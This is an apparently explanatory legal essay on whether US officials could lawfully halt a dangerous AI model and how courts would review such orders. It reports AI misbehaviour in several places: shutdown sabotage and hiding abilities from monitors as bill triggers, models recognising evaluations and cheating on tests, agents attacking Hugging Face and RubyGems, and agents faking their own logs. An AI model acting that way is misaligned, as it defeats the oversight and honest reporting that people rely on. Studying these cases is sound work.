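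The company could still argue that export law doesn't cover remote access to its model. Rozenshtein thinks the law plausibly covers model weights, but he doubts that using a model remotely counts as an "export". In January the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it. An export order couldn't directly end the training run in Ohio, but it could bar many of the company's foreign researchers from working on the model, which might slow the run badly or stop it.

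The administration's wider approach to AI also gives courts few standards to apply. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) criticises a presidential order on AI for relying on broad executive discretion and trying to bypass ordinary rule-making. By mid-October the government had not published its framework for AI models, and in *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) pointed out that nobody outside the government could tell which models it covered. A developer can't easily show that officials violated the framework without having seen it.

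An expert panel would help the company only if the law gave the panel's finding legal effect. If the panel merely advised the president, *Dalton* suggests that neither its report nor his decision would be open to APA review. The finding could be reviewable if the law allowed a shutdown only if the panel found that the model was out of control. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed ranchers and irrigation districts to challenge a wildlife agency's expert opinion because the opinion changed what another agency could lawfully do.

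Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed something similar two days before the June letter. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, he called for mandatory third-party testing for several dangers, including loss of control. Under his proposal, the government could block a model based on the results, with safeguards against political favouritism. But Amodei was writing about deploying models, and the hypothetical model is still in training.

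### What if Congress writes an AI trigger?

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that a Democrat and a Republican introduced in July, would remove the foreign-source problem. It would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to shut down an AI system after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include:

- an AI system sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut it down;
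- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from monitors;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

None of these counts if it happens during structured testing. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Disobeying the order could cost up to $20 million a day.

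As introduced, the bill would probably not cover the hypothetical model. It applies to companies that offer the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, and an unreleased model has no customers or revenue. The company would have another strong argument that the government lacked legal authority, even under a law written to address this danger. The secretary could close the gap, because the bill lets officials revise the definitions by rule.

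The company would have a harder time if the model had already been released. A judge could compare the incident with the definition, but the government would often win on that point because nearly any serious malfunction involves a goal that nobody intended. The dispute would then be over whether the order was "proportionate" to the incident, as the bill requires. This limit is useful because a judge could ask why officials shut down a whole system when suspending one account would have been enough.

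| Version of the case | The company's argument that the law doesn't allow the order | What a judge would probably examine |
|---|---|---|
| President uses IEEPA against an American model | Strong | The law closely, the danger hardly at all |
| Foreign hackers are using the cluster | Weak | Both lightly |
| Order under the Defense Production Act | Fairly strong | The law closely, the need for the order lightly |
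| Export-control letter | Uncertain | The limits of the law, with no APA review of the reasons |
| Order by an agency subject to the APA | Depends on the statute | The law, the reasons and the record |
| AI Kill Switch Act as introduced | Strong for an unreleased model, weaker for a released one | Whether the incident fits the definition and the order is proportionate |

Courts would most closely review an agency order issued under a statute with a specific trigger. A president who wanted to avoid that scrutiny would look for a foreign connection or use export controls, even if neither had much to do with the danger.

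### Acting too early and acting too late

Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that fear of catastrophic AI may "normalize" state and federal officials' use of emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. American politics offers some support for this. In December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to pause advanced AI, declared it a national emergency (Gioino, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, 2026). His declaration had no legal effect because only the president can declare a national emergency. But a president who agreed with him could have signed a real declaration the same day, citing a general fear of future models.

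Justice Gorsuch, at least, is worried about emergency powers generally. *Justice Gorsuch on Abuse of Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026) reports a speech in which he complained that "everything is an emergency". A court that shared this view might respond as the tariff majority did, by reading the powers narrowly and leaving the declaration in place.

The opposite worry is that the law would fail in a real emergency. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that if an AI system escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut its electricity. Backup generators might keep the machines running anyway. Colgan and colleagues think that if the companies involved refused to act, the government's realistic way to force a shutdown would be to ask a judge for an order, rather than defend one of its own. Ted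 Lieu, the Democratic sponsor of the Kill Switch bill, likewise says that the government needs "clear authority and process".

Both worries are justified, because the law lets a president declare an emergency over almost anything but might not let him turn off a dangerous model inside the United States. New legislation could correct this, though Congress would have to be more precise than it has been so far. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), by Frazier and Lisa Klaassen, criticizes proposed kill switches because it remains unclear who would use them, what they would turn off and when.

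There is a good case for settling those questions before an emergency. Frazier (2024), in *In Event of an (AI) Emergency*, makes that case for provisions in 35 state constitutions that keep government going after a disaster. Legislatures have rarely used the provisions and courts have not interpreted them, so he wants scholars to work out their meaning in calm conditions. The same reasoning applies to a federal shutdown power. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a disaster that threatens the whole country. The unsettled law matters more when a moderately dangerous system is running on known machines, because the company has time to call its lawyers and officials still care whether the order is legal.

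## Can judges assess the technical and secret evidence behind an AI finding?

A developer that wins by arguing that the government lacked legal authority may never have to discuss how its model behaves. But if an agency acts under a law that grants power only under specific conditions, the court will have to examine the evidence that those conditions were met. Few judges could run a safety test on an AI model or interpret the results, but they regularly review findings on drugs, dams and reactors that they could not have made themselves. They do this mostly by examining how the official reached the conclusion.

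### The reasons an agency gave at the time

A court normally judges an agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time, a rule that comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a utility company's managers from profiting on shares they bought during a reorganisation. It relied on earlier court decisions about managers' duties, but the Supreme Court thought those decisions did not support the order. The justices refused to uphold the order on other grounds and sent the case back. The commission then reached the same result for new reasons, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

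In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), five justices applied the rule to the government's attempt to end a programme that protected immigrants who had arrived as children. The department's original reason was that the programme was unlawful. Nine months later a new secretary added policy reasons, but the majority would not consider them in defence of the original decision. To rely on them, the department would have had to make a new decision.

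Suppose the commerce secretary orders a shutdown because a model has copied itself outside its developer's network, and the logs show that it hasn't. Government lawyers could not defend the order by arguing that the model is good at designing viruses. The secretary could issue a second order on that ground the same afternoon, so the rule might not protect the developer for long, but it makes the agency commit to a reason that engineers can check. The rule applies to agencies, so a president who signs the finding personally can largely avoid it.

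Judges also usually confine themselves to the agency's own record. Under *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), they can go beyond it and question officials if there is strong evidence of bad faith. The trial judge in the census case allowed this, which brought out some of the evidence of Secretary Ross's real motives.

### Predictions at the frontiers of science

Courts are especially deferential when an agency makes a scientific prediction. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had estimated the environmental effects of nuclear fuel, to use when licensing every new plant. It assumed that long-lived waste would never leak once sealed in an underground salt bed. The commission admitted that water might get in, for example after a meteor strike, but thought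 safe storage was more likely. An appeals court ruled that the commission could not exclude that uncertainty from individual licensing decisions.

The justices reversed that ruling without dissent. Justice O'Connor wrote that the commission was making predictions "within its area of special expertise, at the frontiers of science", and that a court reviewing such predictions "must generally be at its most deferential".

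Government lawyers often quote that passage, but it was only one of three reasons for upholding the assumption. O'Connor also stressed that the commission had used the assumption for a limited purpose, not to choose a storage site, and that the assumption was a single figure in a table that deliberately overestimated other harms. The commission had also held years of proceedings and disclosed the main uncertainties, and nobody seriously disputed that its prediction was reasonable. More than forty years later, the United States still has no permanent repository for commercial reactor waste, so the prediction has not yet been tested.

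An emergency finding about AI would lack most of these features. Officials might have only hours to make it, the developer would dispute it, and the whole order would depend on it. No American agency has comparable experience regulating AI models.

O'Connor also distinguished scientific predictions from "simple findings of fact". The government would have a good claim to deference on its prediction that a model that switched off its monitoring in a laboratory test would do so again outside the laboratory. It would have a much weaker claim on whether the model switched off its monitoring in the test, which is a question of fact even if only an engineer can read the logs.

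Adler (2021) argues in *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny* that courts should withdraw this special deference when a measure restricts a constitutional right. That approach would help a developer fighting a ban on publishing its model, but the Supreme Court has not followed it consistently, as *Humanitarian Law Project* shows.

### Evidence the company cannot see

The government may say that its best evidence, such as an intercepted message showing that foreign hackers have stolen a model, is classified. After the September 11 attacks, Congress amended IEEPA to let the government show such evidence to the judge alone, and the appeals court in Chicago accepted the procedure in the Global Relief case. But the judge then hears only one side, which is a particular problem when the evidence is technical. A judge probably wouldn't notice that an analyst had misread a server log, though an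 engineer from the company might see it at once.

An unclassified summary gives the company something to answer. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* (2012), the Treasury had frozen an Oregon charity's assets partly on secret evidence. The Ninth Circuit held that the department should have considered giving the charity a summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance read the evidence. The charity still lost on this point because the judges thought disclosure would not have changed the result. But a summary can be too vague to help. The company's engineers would have no specific claim to check if the summary stated only that intelligence indicates a "compromise" of the model.

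Lawyers with clearances have read classified evidence in the Guantánamo detention cases, but they generally could not discuss it with their clients. An AI company's lawyer would badly need to discuss such evidence with the company's engineers. Developers that do classified work already have some staff with clearances, who could help if the government agreed, but *Egan* would make a refusal hard to challenge.

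The state-secrets privilege removes evidence from a case, sometimes without the judge reading it. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The Air Force said that releasing it would compromise secret equipment on board, and the Supreme Court upheld the claim without looking at the report. The families obtained the report about half a century later. It described maintenance failures and crew errors but contained very little about the secret equipment.

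If a government invoked the privilege while defending its own emergency finding, it could not rely on the evidence it had withheld. But it might get the whole suit dismissed by persuading the court that it could not defend itself without revealing the secret.

Evans would give the government more deference when it is trying to keep an adversary from getting stronger, partly because the evidence is more likely to be secret. He would give it less when it is protecting domestic industry, where most of the facts are public. The theft of a model by a foreign state would fall into his first category. A malfunction inside an American data centre fits neither category well, and most of the evidence would be in the developer's own logs. The company would know more than the officials, so secrecy would be a poor reason to defer to the government.

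### Secret evidence in the TikTok case

The Supreme Court decided *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), a case about technology and national security, without using the classified evidence that the government had filed in the appeals court in Washington. TikTok had tried to keep that evidence out, or else have the court appoint a special master, an outsider who helps with a case, to reduce the unfairness, according to Lawfare. The appeals judges upheld the law on the public record, so they denied the request for a special master as moot, as they noted in a later order in the D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. v. Merrick Garland*.

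The Supreme Court also relied only on the public record. Justice Gorsuch welcomed this in a separate opinion, writing, "Efforts to inject secret evidence into judicial proceedings present obvious constitutional concerns" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Classified Evidence in the Tiktok Case*, 2025).

The public evidence was sufficient partly because the two sides agreed on so much. TikTok did not seriously dispute how much data the app collected or how a hostile government could use it, but argued that China was unlikely to demand the data. The company also said in its *Petitioners Emergency Motion for Injunction* (2024) that the government had repeatedly admitted having no evidence that China had ever misused data or manipulated content in this way. The justices still accepted the danger as a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, such as the requirement under Chinese law that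 TikTok's parent company assist the country's intelligence work.

The decision offers only limited support for an emergency finding. The justices deferred to "the predictive judgments of Congress", as quoted in the ABA Journal, and Congress had passed the law with support from both parties. An official who signs a finding overnight has no such backing. The justices also urged caution in applying old rules to new technology and described their analysis as narrow, since they had only a week between the hearing and the ruling. They did not have to decide what a court should do if the public evidence is too weak and only the secret file could justify the measure, which could easily happen in an AI emergency.

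### Experts who work for the court

Judges can get technical help of their own, although they rarely do. Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may appoint an expert, whom both sides can question. A judge may also appoint a technical adviser, who explains difficult concepts but does not give evidence.

In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was handling thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants, appointed four scientists to examine whether the implants caused disease. The panel reported in late 1998 that the research did not show that they did. This gave the courts an independent answer, but it took about two years. The court that oversees foreign-intelligence surveillance can get advice faster because since 2015 it has kept a list of outside advisers who are eligible for security clearances, including some experts in communications technology.

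In an APA case, a court's expert could explain the agency's evidence but would not normally produce new evidence, for example by retesting the model. Independent experts on the most advanced models would also be hard to find. Most people who know these models well work for a developer or a competitor, or need a developer's cooperation to do their research.

### What tests, logs and company reports can prove

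An official who believes a model is dangerous could cite tests, logs of what the model did, the developer's own account or an outside investigation. The developer could dispute any of these and could use the same kinds of evidence to argue that the model is safe.

Tests are harder to interpret if the model knows it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, examines models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. Good behaviour under those conditions is weak evidence of how a model would behave in ordinary use. Bad behaviour is also hard to interpret, because the model may have treated the situation as an exercise.

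Testers also make mistakes. UK AISI once set up a hacking test incorrectly, so no model could solve it. One model tried to cheat so persistently that it set off a security alert. Anyone who looked only at the score would have concluded that the model lacked the skill, and would have missed the more worrying cheating attempts recorded in the log. The institute also treats its count of cheating attempts as a minimum, because its monitoring may have missed some.

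A court could not always wait for a neutral body to repeat a test. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests after agents in one of them acted against real people. The institute reported the incident in August and was ready to resume most testing only around the start of October.

Logs seem more like ordinary evidence, but the developer holds them and may not know there is anything to find. *Suspicious Minds* (Cullen O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) notes that OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a software service, in May 2026 and that independent researchers discovered this only months later. A developer's admission that its model misbehaved is fairly strong evidence, since companies have little reason to invent such an admission, but judges should be more cautious about a developer's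 assurance that the harm was small.

These problems may get worse. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) argues that researchers urgently need better ways to measure whether AI is safe.

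### The record of the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows what a detailed record can contain and how long it takes to assemble. On July 16, the company disclosed that an AI agent had been inside its systems, but it did not know whose it was. Five days later, OpenAI said the agent was its own, according to the security software company ElcomSoft.

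OpenAI then invited three outsiders to study what its agents had done. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, the last ending on August 16, and published their findings on August 26, more than six weeks after the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning, and interviews with nine OpenAI researchers. The investigators identified roughly 700 agents in the attack, whereas earlier accounts had described one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

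A lawyer cross-examining the three investigators would still have plenty to ask about, much of which they raised themselves:

- OpenAI and the investigators agreed not to cover how well the company's safeguards had worked, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version. The investigators said that any important removals were marked.
- OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. It supplied a much fuller set for the third visit, after the investigators had pointed out gaps.
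- Over 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had faked. The fakes the investigators found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out better-hidden changes.
- There was so much material that the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, and they made errors such as overlooking a large amount of data.

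Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged worrying that their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said this worry influenced some of their editing decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day, covering events before and after the period the outsiders studied, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check key findings. The METR and Redwood team did not check that account. A court would therefore have good independent evidence of what the agents did, but would depend more on OpenAI and its advisers to explain why the safeguards failed.

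An agency could rely on both documents despite these limits, because the APA does not hold agencies to the rules of evidence used at trials. At a trial like the one over the Portland deployment, the investigators would probably have to defend their methods in person. In 2025 a committee of the federal judiciary proposed that machine-generated evidence have to meet the same standards as expert testimony. Under such a rule, a judge might have to decide whether the AI agents' analysis was reliable before considering it.

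### Is uncertainty a reason to defer?

In the Anthropic case, the best argument for deference was that a court demanding proof would make the government wait for a failure. The argument is stronger in an emergency, when a thorough investigation would take weeks. It is stronger still when models can recognise that they are being tested, because an official can then reasonably distrust a good result. A rich developer could also pay experts to find faults in almost any test.

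But an official could use the same reasoning to make a finding impossible to refute, by treating bad results as proof of danger and good results as proof that the model is hiding it. A judge could guard against this by asking what evidence would have led the official to the opposite conclusion. An official who cannot name such evidence is relying on a general suspicion of AI, which would justify shutting down any model.

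Two appeals judges in Washington had a similar argument in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a case about lead in petrol. Judge David Bazelon thought that "technically illiterate judges" could not reliably review scientific evidence and should focus on making agencies follow fair, open procedures. Judge Harold Leventhal replied that judges had to learn enough of the science to tell whether an agency's reasoning made sense. Two years later, in an earlier round of the nuclear-waste dispute, the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot require agencies to follow more procedures than the law requires. That made Bazelon's approach much harder to follow, so judges mostly compare an agency's reasoning with its record.

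LeClercq's *Judicial Review of Emergency Administration* examined 51 lower-court decisions from September 2020 to July 2021 that reviewed federal agencies' COVID-19 measures under the Administrative Procedure Act. Judges ruled against the agency in more than half of them, often because it had not explained evidence that contradicted its decision. LeClercq also found that many of the measures came from presidential orders or agendas and not necessarily from the agencies' expertise. But the cases included disputes about loans, visas and evictions, which judges understand better than virology. The study is good evidence that courts can find careless reasoning in an emergency, but weaker evidence that they can resolve a scientific dispute.

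Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* suggests asking whether the government made an operational decision or imposed a legal sanction, whether the security reason fits the consequences, and whether the record supports that reason. A judge needs little technical training to compare the reason with the consequences and the record. The distinction between operations and sanctions is harder to apply to an AI shutdown, which severely restricts a private company but may be meant only to prevent an accident.

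As with the Anthropic finding, a judge could ask whether the people who assessed the risk had real expertise, whether the official answered the developer's evidence, and whether the official kept to one explanation. Honest officials also change their explanations as new evidence comes in. An official who certified an emergency on July 16 might have described one agent of unknown origin attacking Hugging Face, and would have had to correct both the number of agents and their origin by late August. A judge has good reason to trust an official less after a change like the one in the Anthropic case, where the government retreated from its claim about remote access after the company contradicted it, but kept the finding.

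These checks would not catch an honest mistake in a well-documented finding. To catch one, a judge would often have to choose between experts who disagree about what a model will do next. O'Connor's deference makes sense in that kind of dispute, but much less sense in a dispute about whether anyone read the logs before signing the order.

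## Does judicial review slow an emergency response?

An American emergency order normally takes effect as soon as an official signs it, and a lawsuit alone does not suspend it. Judicial review can therefore delay the response only if a judge blocks the order while the case is pending, or if officials hold back because they expect a judge to block it. Both happen, but in several of the best-known cases the government kept using the disputed power for months while the courts considered it.

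### What it takes to block an order

A plaintiff who can't wait for a final judgment can ask for interim relief. A temporary restraining order usually lasts up to 14 days, and a preliminary injunction can last until the case ends. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), a plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction must show that they are likely to win, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without it, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that the injunction would serve the public interest.

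*Winter* itself involved a kind of emergency finding. The Navy was training with sonar off southern California. Environmental groups said the noise injured whales and other marine mammals, and argued that the Navy should first have written a full environmental impact statement. A White House council excused the Navy from the usual procedure because of "emergency circumstances", but the lower courts doubted that this was lawful and ordered the Navy, among other things, to turn off the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards.

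The Supreme Court lifted the restrictions the Navy had challenged. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the lower courts were wrong to treat a mere possibility of irreparable harm as enough. He also held that the need for realistic training outweighed even a likely injury to the animals, so the justices didn't have to decide whether the groups were right about the law. The appeals court had told the Navy it could return to court if the restrictions prevented it from training. Roberts answered that the Navy didn't have to wait for that, because "by then it may be too late".

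He added that military interests do not always prevail. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, preferred a sliding scale, on which a plaintiff with a very strong legal case needs to show less harm.

Unlike an injunction, which tells someone what to do, a stay suspends an order or ruling. The test for a stay, from the Supreme Court's *Nken v. Holder* (2009), is nearly the same as the test for an injunction. The applicant must make a strong showing of likely success and face irreparable injury, and the court then considers the harm to others and the public interest. The government must also meet this test when it loses in a trial court and wants to keep its order in force during the appeal.

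In *Nken v. Holder*, Jean Marc Nken, from Cameroon, asked to stay in the United States while a court reviewed his asylum case. The Supreme Court said that deportation was not in itself an irreparable harm, partly because the government had told it that people who won their cases were helped to return. In 2012 the government admitted to the Court that this account had been too favorable, according to an encyclopedia entry on the case. Judges deciding on interim relief often rely on officials to tell them whether a harm can be undone, and they have little time to check.

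Justice Kennedy regretted in *Nken* that nobody had given the Court figures comparing stays with final results. *Justice on the Fly*, by Marouf, Kagan and Gill, later found that appeals courts had refused stays in about half of the appeals that immigrants went on to win. Not every refusal was a mistake, since a person with a good case may still fail to show irreparable harm. But the figure suggests that early rulings are a poor guide to who is right, and that in these cases the immigrants bore much of the risk.

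### How the tests would apply to an AI order

In the earlier hypothetical, the president has stopped an Ohio developer's training run under IEEPA. The developer has a strong argument that the Act doesn't authorise the order, but that may not be enough to get the run restarted.

The developer would first have to show irreparable harm. In the steel case, the government argued that the companies did not need an injunction because they could claim compensation later. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, partly because it doubted that the companies could recover the money and partly because the damage would be hard to measure. Those reasons would help an AI developer, which could lose customers and staff to rivals. But engineers save copies of a model throughout training, so they could probably resume a halted run from the last copy. The main losses would be time and the cost of idle machines.

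The developer would have more trouble with the balance of hardships, because idle machines cost only money, while a dangerous model might do permanent harm. After *Winter*, a judge could refuse an injunction on that ground alone, even if the company would probably win the case. The developer's best answer would be that the Navy's senior officers in that case had given specific reasons why the restrictions would spoil their training. A certification of danger without such reasons would deserve less weight.

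In April 2026, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 finding against Anthropic, though it accepted that the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). By then, the Pentagon had ended its contracts with Anthropic, begun removing Claude and barred contractors from using the company as a subcontractor on Pentagon work, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

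A judge can leave an emergency order in force while limiting what officials do under it. In 1952 the Supreme Court let the government keep control of the steel mills it had seized while the justices considered the case, but forbade the commerce secretary to change the workers' terms of employment. A court could similarly leave an AI shutdown in force but forbid officials to make the developer delete the model.

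### Administrative stays

Even if a judge blocks an emergency order, the block may not last long. An appeals court can issue an administrative stay, which briefly pauses the judge's ruling while the court decides whether to grant a full stay. When Judge Breyer ruled against the Los Angeles Guard deployment on June 12, 2025, he delayed the effect of his ruling until noon the next day. The Ninth Circuit paused it that same evening, so it still had not taken effect when the court granted a full stay a week later.

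Administrative stays suit emergencies because a court can grant one in hours without forming a view of the case. They are also easy to abuse. In *United States v. Texas* (2024), Justice Barrett wrote that such a stay should last no longer than the court needs to make an intelligent decision on the motion for a stay pending appeal. She worried that a court might leave one in place to avoid applying the *Nken* test. The parties may also learn little from the Supreme Court, which, as a commentator in Reason observed, rarely explains its rulings on emergency applications.

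### Who does an injunction protect?

An order that a judge has blocked may still apply to everyone who did not sue. In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), six Supreme Court justices held that federal courts probably lack the power to issue universal injunctions, which stop the government from applying a policy to anyone. The case arose from President Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States. The justices did not consider whether that order was lawful.

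Justice Barrett wrote for the majority that a court may give complete relief to the plaintiffs before it, but no more. She gave the example of a person who sues a neighbour for playing loud music. The judge can only help the plaintiff by ordering the neighbour to turn the music down, which also helps the rest of the street. That wider benefit is incidental, and only the plaintiff can enforce the order.

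The government argued that universal injunctions force courts to rush important decisions, and that it must win every case because a single loss can block a policy for everyone. Justice Barrett described these arguments but based the decision on the fact that English courts issued no similar orders at the time of America's founding.

Plaintiffs can still get broad relief. People in the same position can bring a class action, and a federal court in New Hampshire certified a nationwide class against the citizenship order on July 10, 2025, less than two weeks after *CASA*. Later that month, courts upheld broad injunctions for states that said narrower ones would not protect them, according to *Trump v CASA*, an online guide to the decision. Notice & Comment's *What Trump v. CASA Means for the Future of Universal Relief* points out that the Supreme Court's order had several qualifications. The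 justices also left open whether a court that sets aside an agency's action under the APA cancels it for everyone.

*CASA* would make little difference if the government ordered one AI developer to stop one training run, because an injunction for that developer would block the whole order. It would matter more if the president halted every training run above a certain size. A company that won in court could resume training while its rivals could not, so each rival would have a strong reason to sue too. They might not be able to bring a class action, because that requires a group too large for everyone to join the lawsuit individually, and only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. Their business customers could form a large enough class, but would have more trouble showing that the order itself injured them.

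*CASA* also makes that situation safer, because a judge who wrongly found no danger would release only one company's models rather than the whole industry's.

### How long have courts taken?

The table counts days from the government's act. The first results column shows when a court first granted anyone an order, leaving out refusals. The next column shows when the main ruling on appeal came, though some of the disputes continued afterwards.

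| Government act | First order granted | Main appeal decided | Did the measure stay in force in between? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure of the steel mills, April 8, 1952 | Day 22 | Day 55 | Yes |
| Lawsuit over the Pentagon Papers, June 14, 1971 | Day 1, in the government's favour | Day 16 | The New York Times stopped publishing them |
| Alien Enemies Act proclamation, published March 15, 2025 | Same day | Day 23, on where detainees must sue | No, but planes had already left |
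| Worldwide tariffs, April 2, 2025 | Day 56 | Day 324 | Yes |
| Los Angeles Guard takeover, June 7, 2025 | Day 5 | Day 503 | Yes, for about six months, until the deployment ended |
| Anthropic findings, announced February 27, 2026 | Day 27 | Day 210 | Partly |

In the steel case, a judge refused a restraining order on April 9, the day after the seizure, because he thought the balance of hardships favoured the government. *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, a case summary on a Georgia State University site, records that another judge heard the companies on April 24 and 25. He ruled for them on April 30, but an appeals court suspended his injunction the same day. The government therefore kept legal control of the mills until it lost in the Supreme Court on June 2.

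President Truman's lawyers said that the seizure procedure in the Defense Production Act was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming for the crisis". They were worried about delay from a law Congress had written, not from judges. But the final ruling did have a downside, because the steelworkers then went on strike for 53 days.

The tariff case took much longer. The trade court struck down the tariffs after eight weeks, but importers kept paying them during the appeals. The Supreme Court heard the case on November 5, 2025, according to *The IEEPA Tariffs Decision in the US Supreme Court*, and took another 107 days to rule. Review did not slow the president's response to what he called an emergency, and the delay mainly affected the importers.

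The Anthropic figures depend on the starting date. In its petition to the D.C. Circuit, the company began its account with Hegseth's public directive of February 27. If the count starts with his formal determination on March 3, the first injunction came on day 23 and the D.C. Circuit's ruling on day 206. The company caused some of the wait itself by suing ten days after the directive. Judge Lin then took 17 days to block the measures before her. The section 4713 exclusion stayed in force while the D.C. Circuit reviewed it, and the court then upheld it.

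A judge in Washington ruled against the Alien Enemies Act deportations within hours and told the government to turn back any planes in the air, but the planes flew on to El Salvador. Even a same-day ruling can be too late if officials act in a way a court can't easily reverse, so an order to delete a model would need faster review than an order to pause one.

These are famous cases, and courts hurried most of them, so ordinary challenges probably take longer. The table also leaves out two cases in which interim relief stopped the government. Judge Immergut kept the Guard out of Portland, and court orders kept troops from deploying around Chicago from October 2025 until the Supreme Court ruled in December. If the danger in either city had been as serious as the president said, that delay might have caused harm.

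It is much harder to tell how often officials hold back because they fear a lawsuit, since an order that nobody signs leaves no court record. These cases include only officials who went ahead, and those officials don't look timid. Truman acted a few hours before the strike was due, and Hegseth announced his finding before his department had finished the memorandum to support it.

### When the government has to ask first

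The Pentagon Papers case is the exception in the table because the government needed a court order before it could act. In June 1971 The New York Times began publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. No law let the president stop a newspaper by decree, so the Justice Department went to court. *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts* (Kobrick, 2019) describes how Judge Murray Gurfein granted a temporary order the next day, reasoning that a short pause would do the newspaper less harm than publication might do to national security. He then heard evidence, some of it behind closed doors, and on June 19 refused to extend the ban, though he left it in place for the appeal.

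The government got its first court order in a day, but that didn't keep the documents from being published. The Washington Post had obtained its own copy and started publishing on June 18. A judge in Washington refused to stop it, but an appeals court overruled him. On June 30 the Supreme Court ruled for both newspapers by six votes to three.

The justices disagreed about whether the courts had been too slow or too fast. Justice Black thought even the temporary bans were a flagrant violation of the First Amendment. The three dissenters thought the courts had rushed. One of them, Chief Justice Burger, pointed out that the Times had studied the papers for three months, while judges had only days to decide whether they were dangerous.

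Colgan and colleagues suggest that the government might also have to take this route against a dangerous AI system. Judging by the 1971 case, a judge could respond within a day if officials had a credible argument, and would probably accept a short pause to hear the evidence. A developer would usually have a weaker free-speech claim than a newspaper. But an order against one company would not bind someone else who already had a copy of the model, much as the order against the Times did not bind the Post.

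### Orders that end before a court rules

Review can also fail because an order expires before a court rules on it. The D.C. Circuit held the first Campbell coal-plant order unlawful on day 476, though the order had lasted only 90 days. The Commerce Department's June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. Even if the company had sued at once, a court working at the pace of Judge Lin's first injunction might not have ruled until around the time the restrictions ended.

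Federal courts normally dismiss a case as moot once a ruling can no longer affect the parties. They make an exception for disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The plaintiff must show that the measure ends too soon for full judicial review and that they can reasonably expect to face the same measure again. In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court treated two years as too short for full review of a government contract, so almost any AI emergency order would meet the first requirement.

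The developer would have more trouble showing that the order was likely to return. It could point to a series of renewals or a statement that officials would use the power again, but it would struggle if the government quietly lifted the order and said the danger had passed. The government can also change the plaintiff's situation, as it did in the Fifth Circuit's Alien Enemies Act case when it deported the men under other laws.

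A case can lose much of its practical value without becoming moot. On March 6, 2026, the Pentagon told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny. That deadline fell on September 2, about three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled. Even if Anthropic had won, it might have had to persuade offices that had switched to a competitor to come back.

### Comparing the costs

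A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the harm from delay compares with the harm from error. Suppose an official orders an AI system to halt, and the finding behind the order has a 60% chance of being sound. If the finding is sound, each day without the halt causes 100 units of harm. If it is unsound, each day of the halt causes 10. Assume for now that the courts always reach the right answer.

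| Procedure | Calculation | Expected cost |
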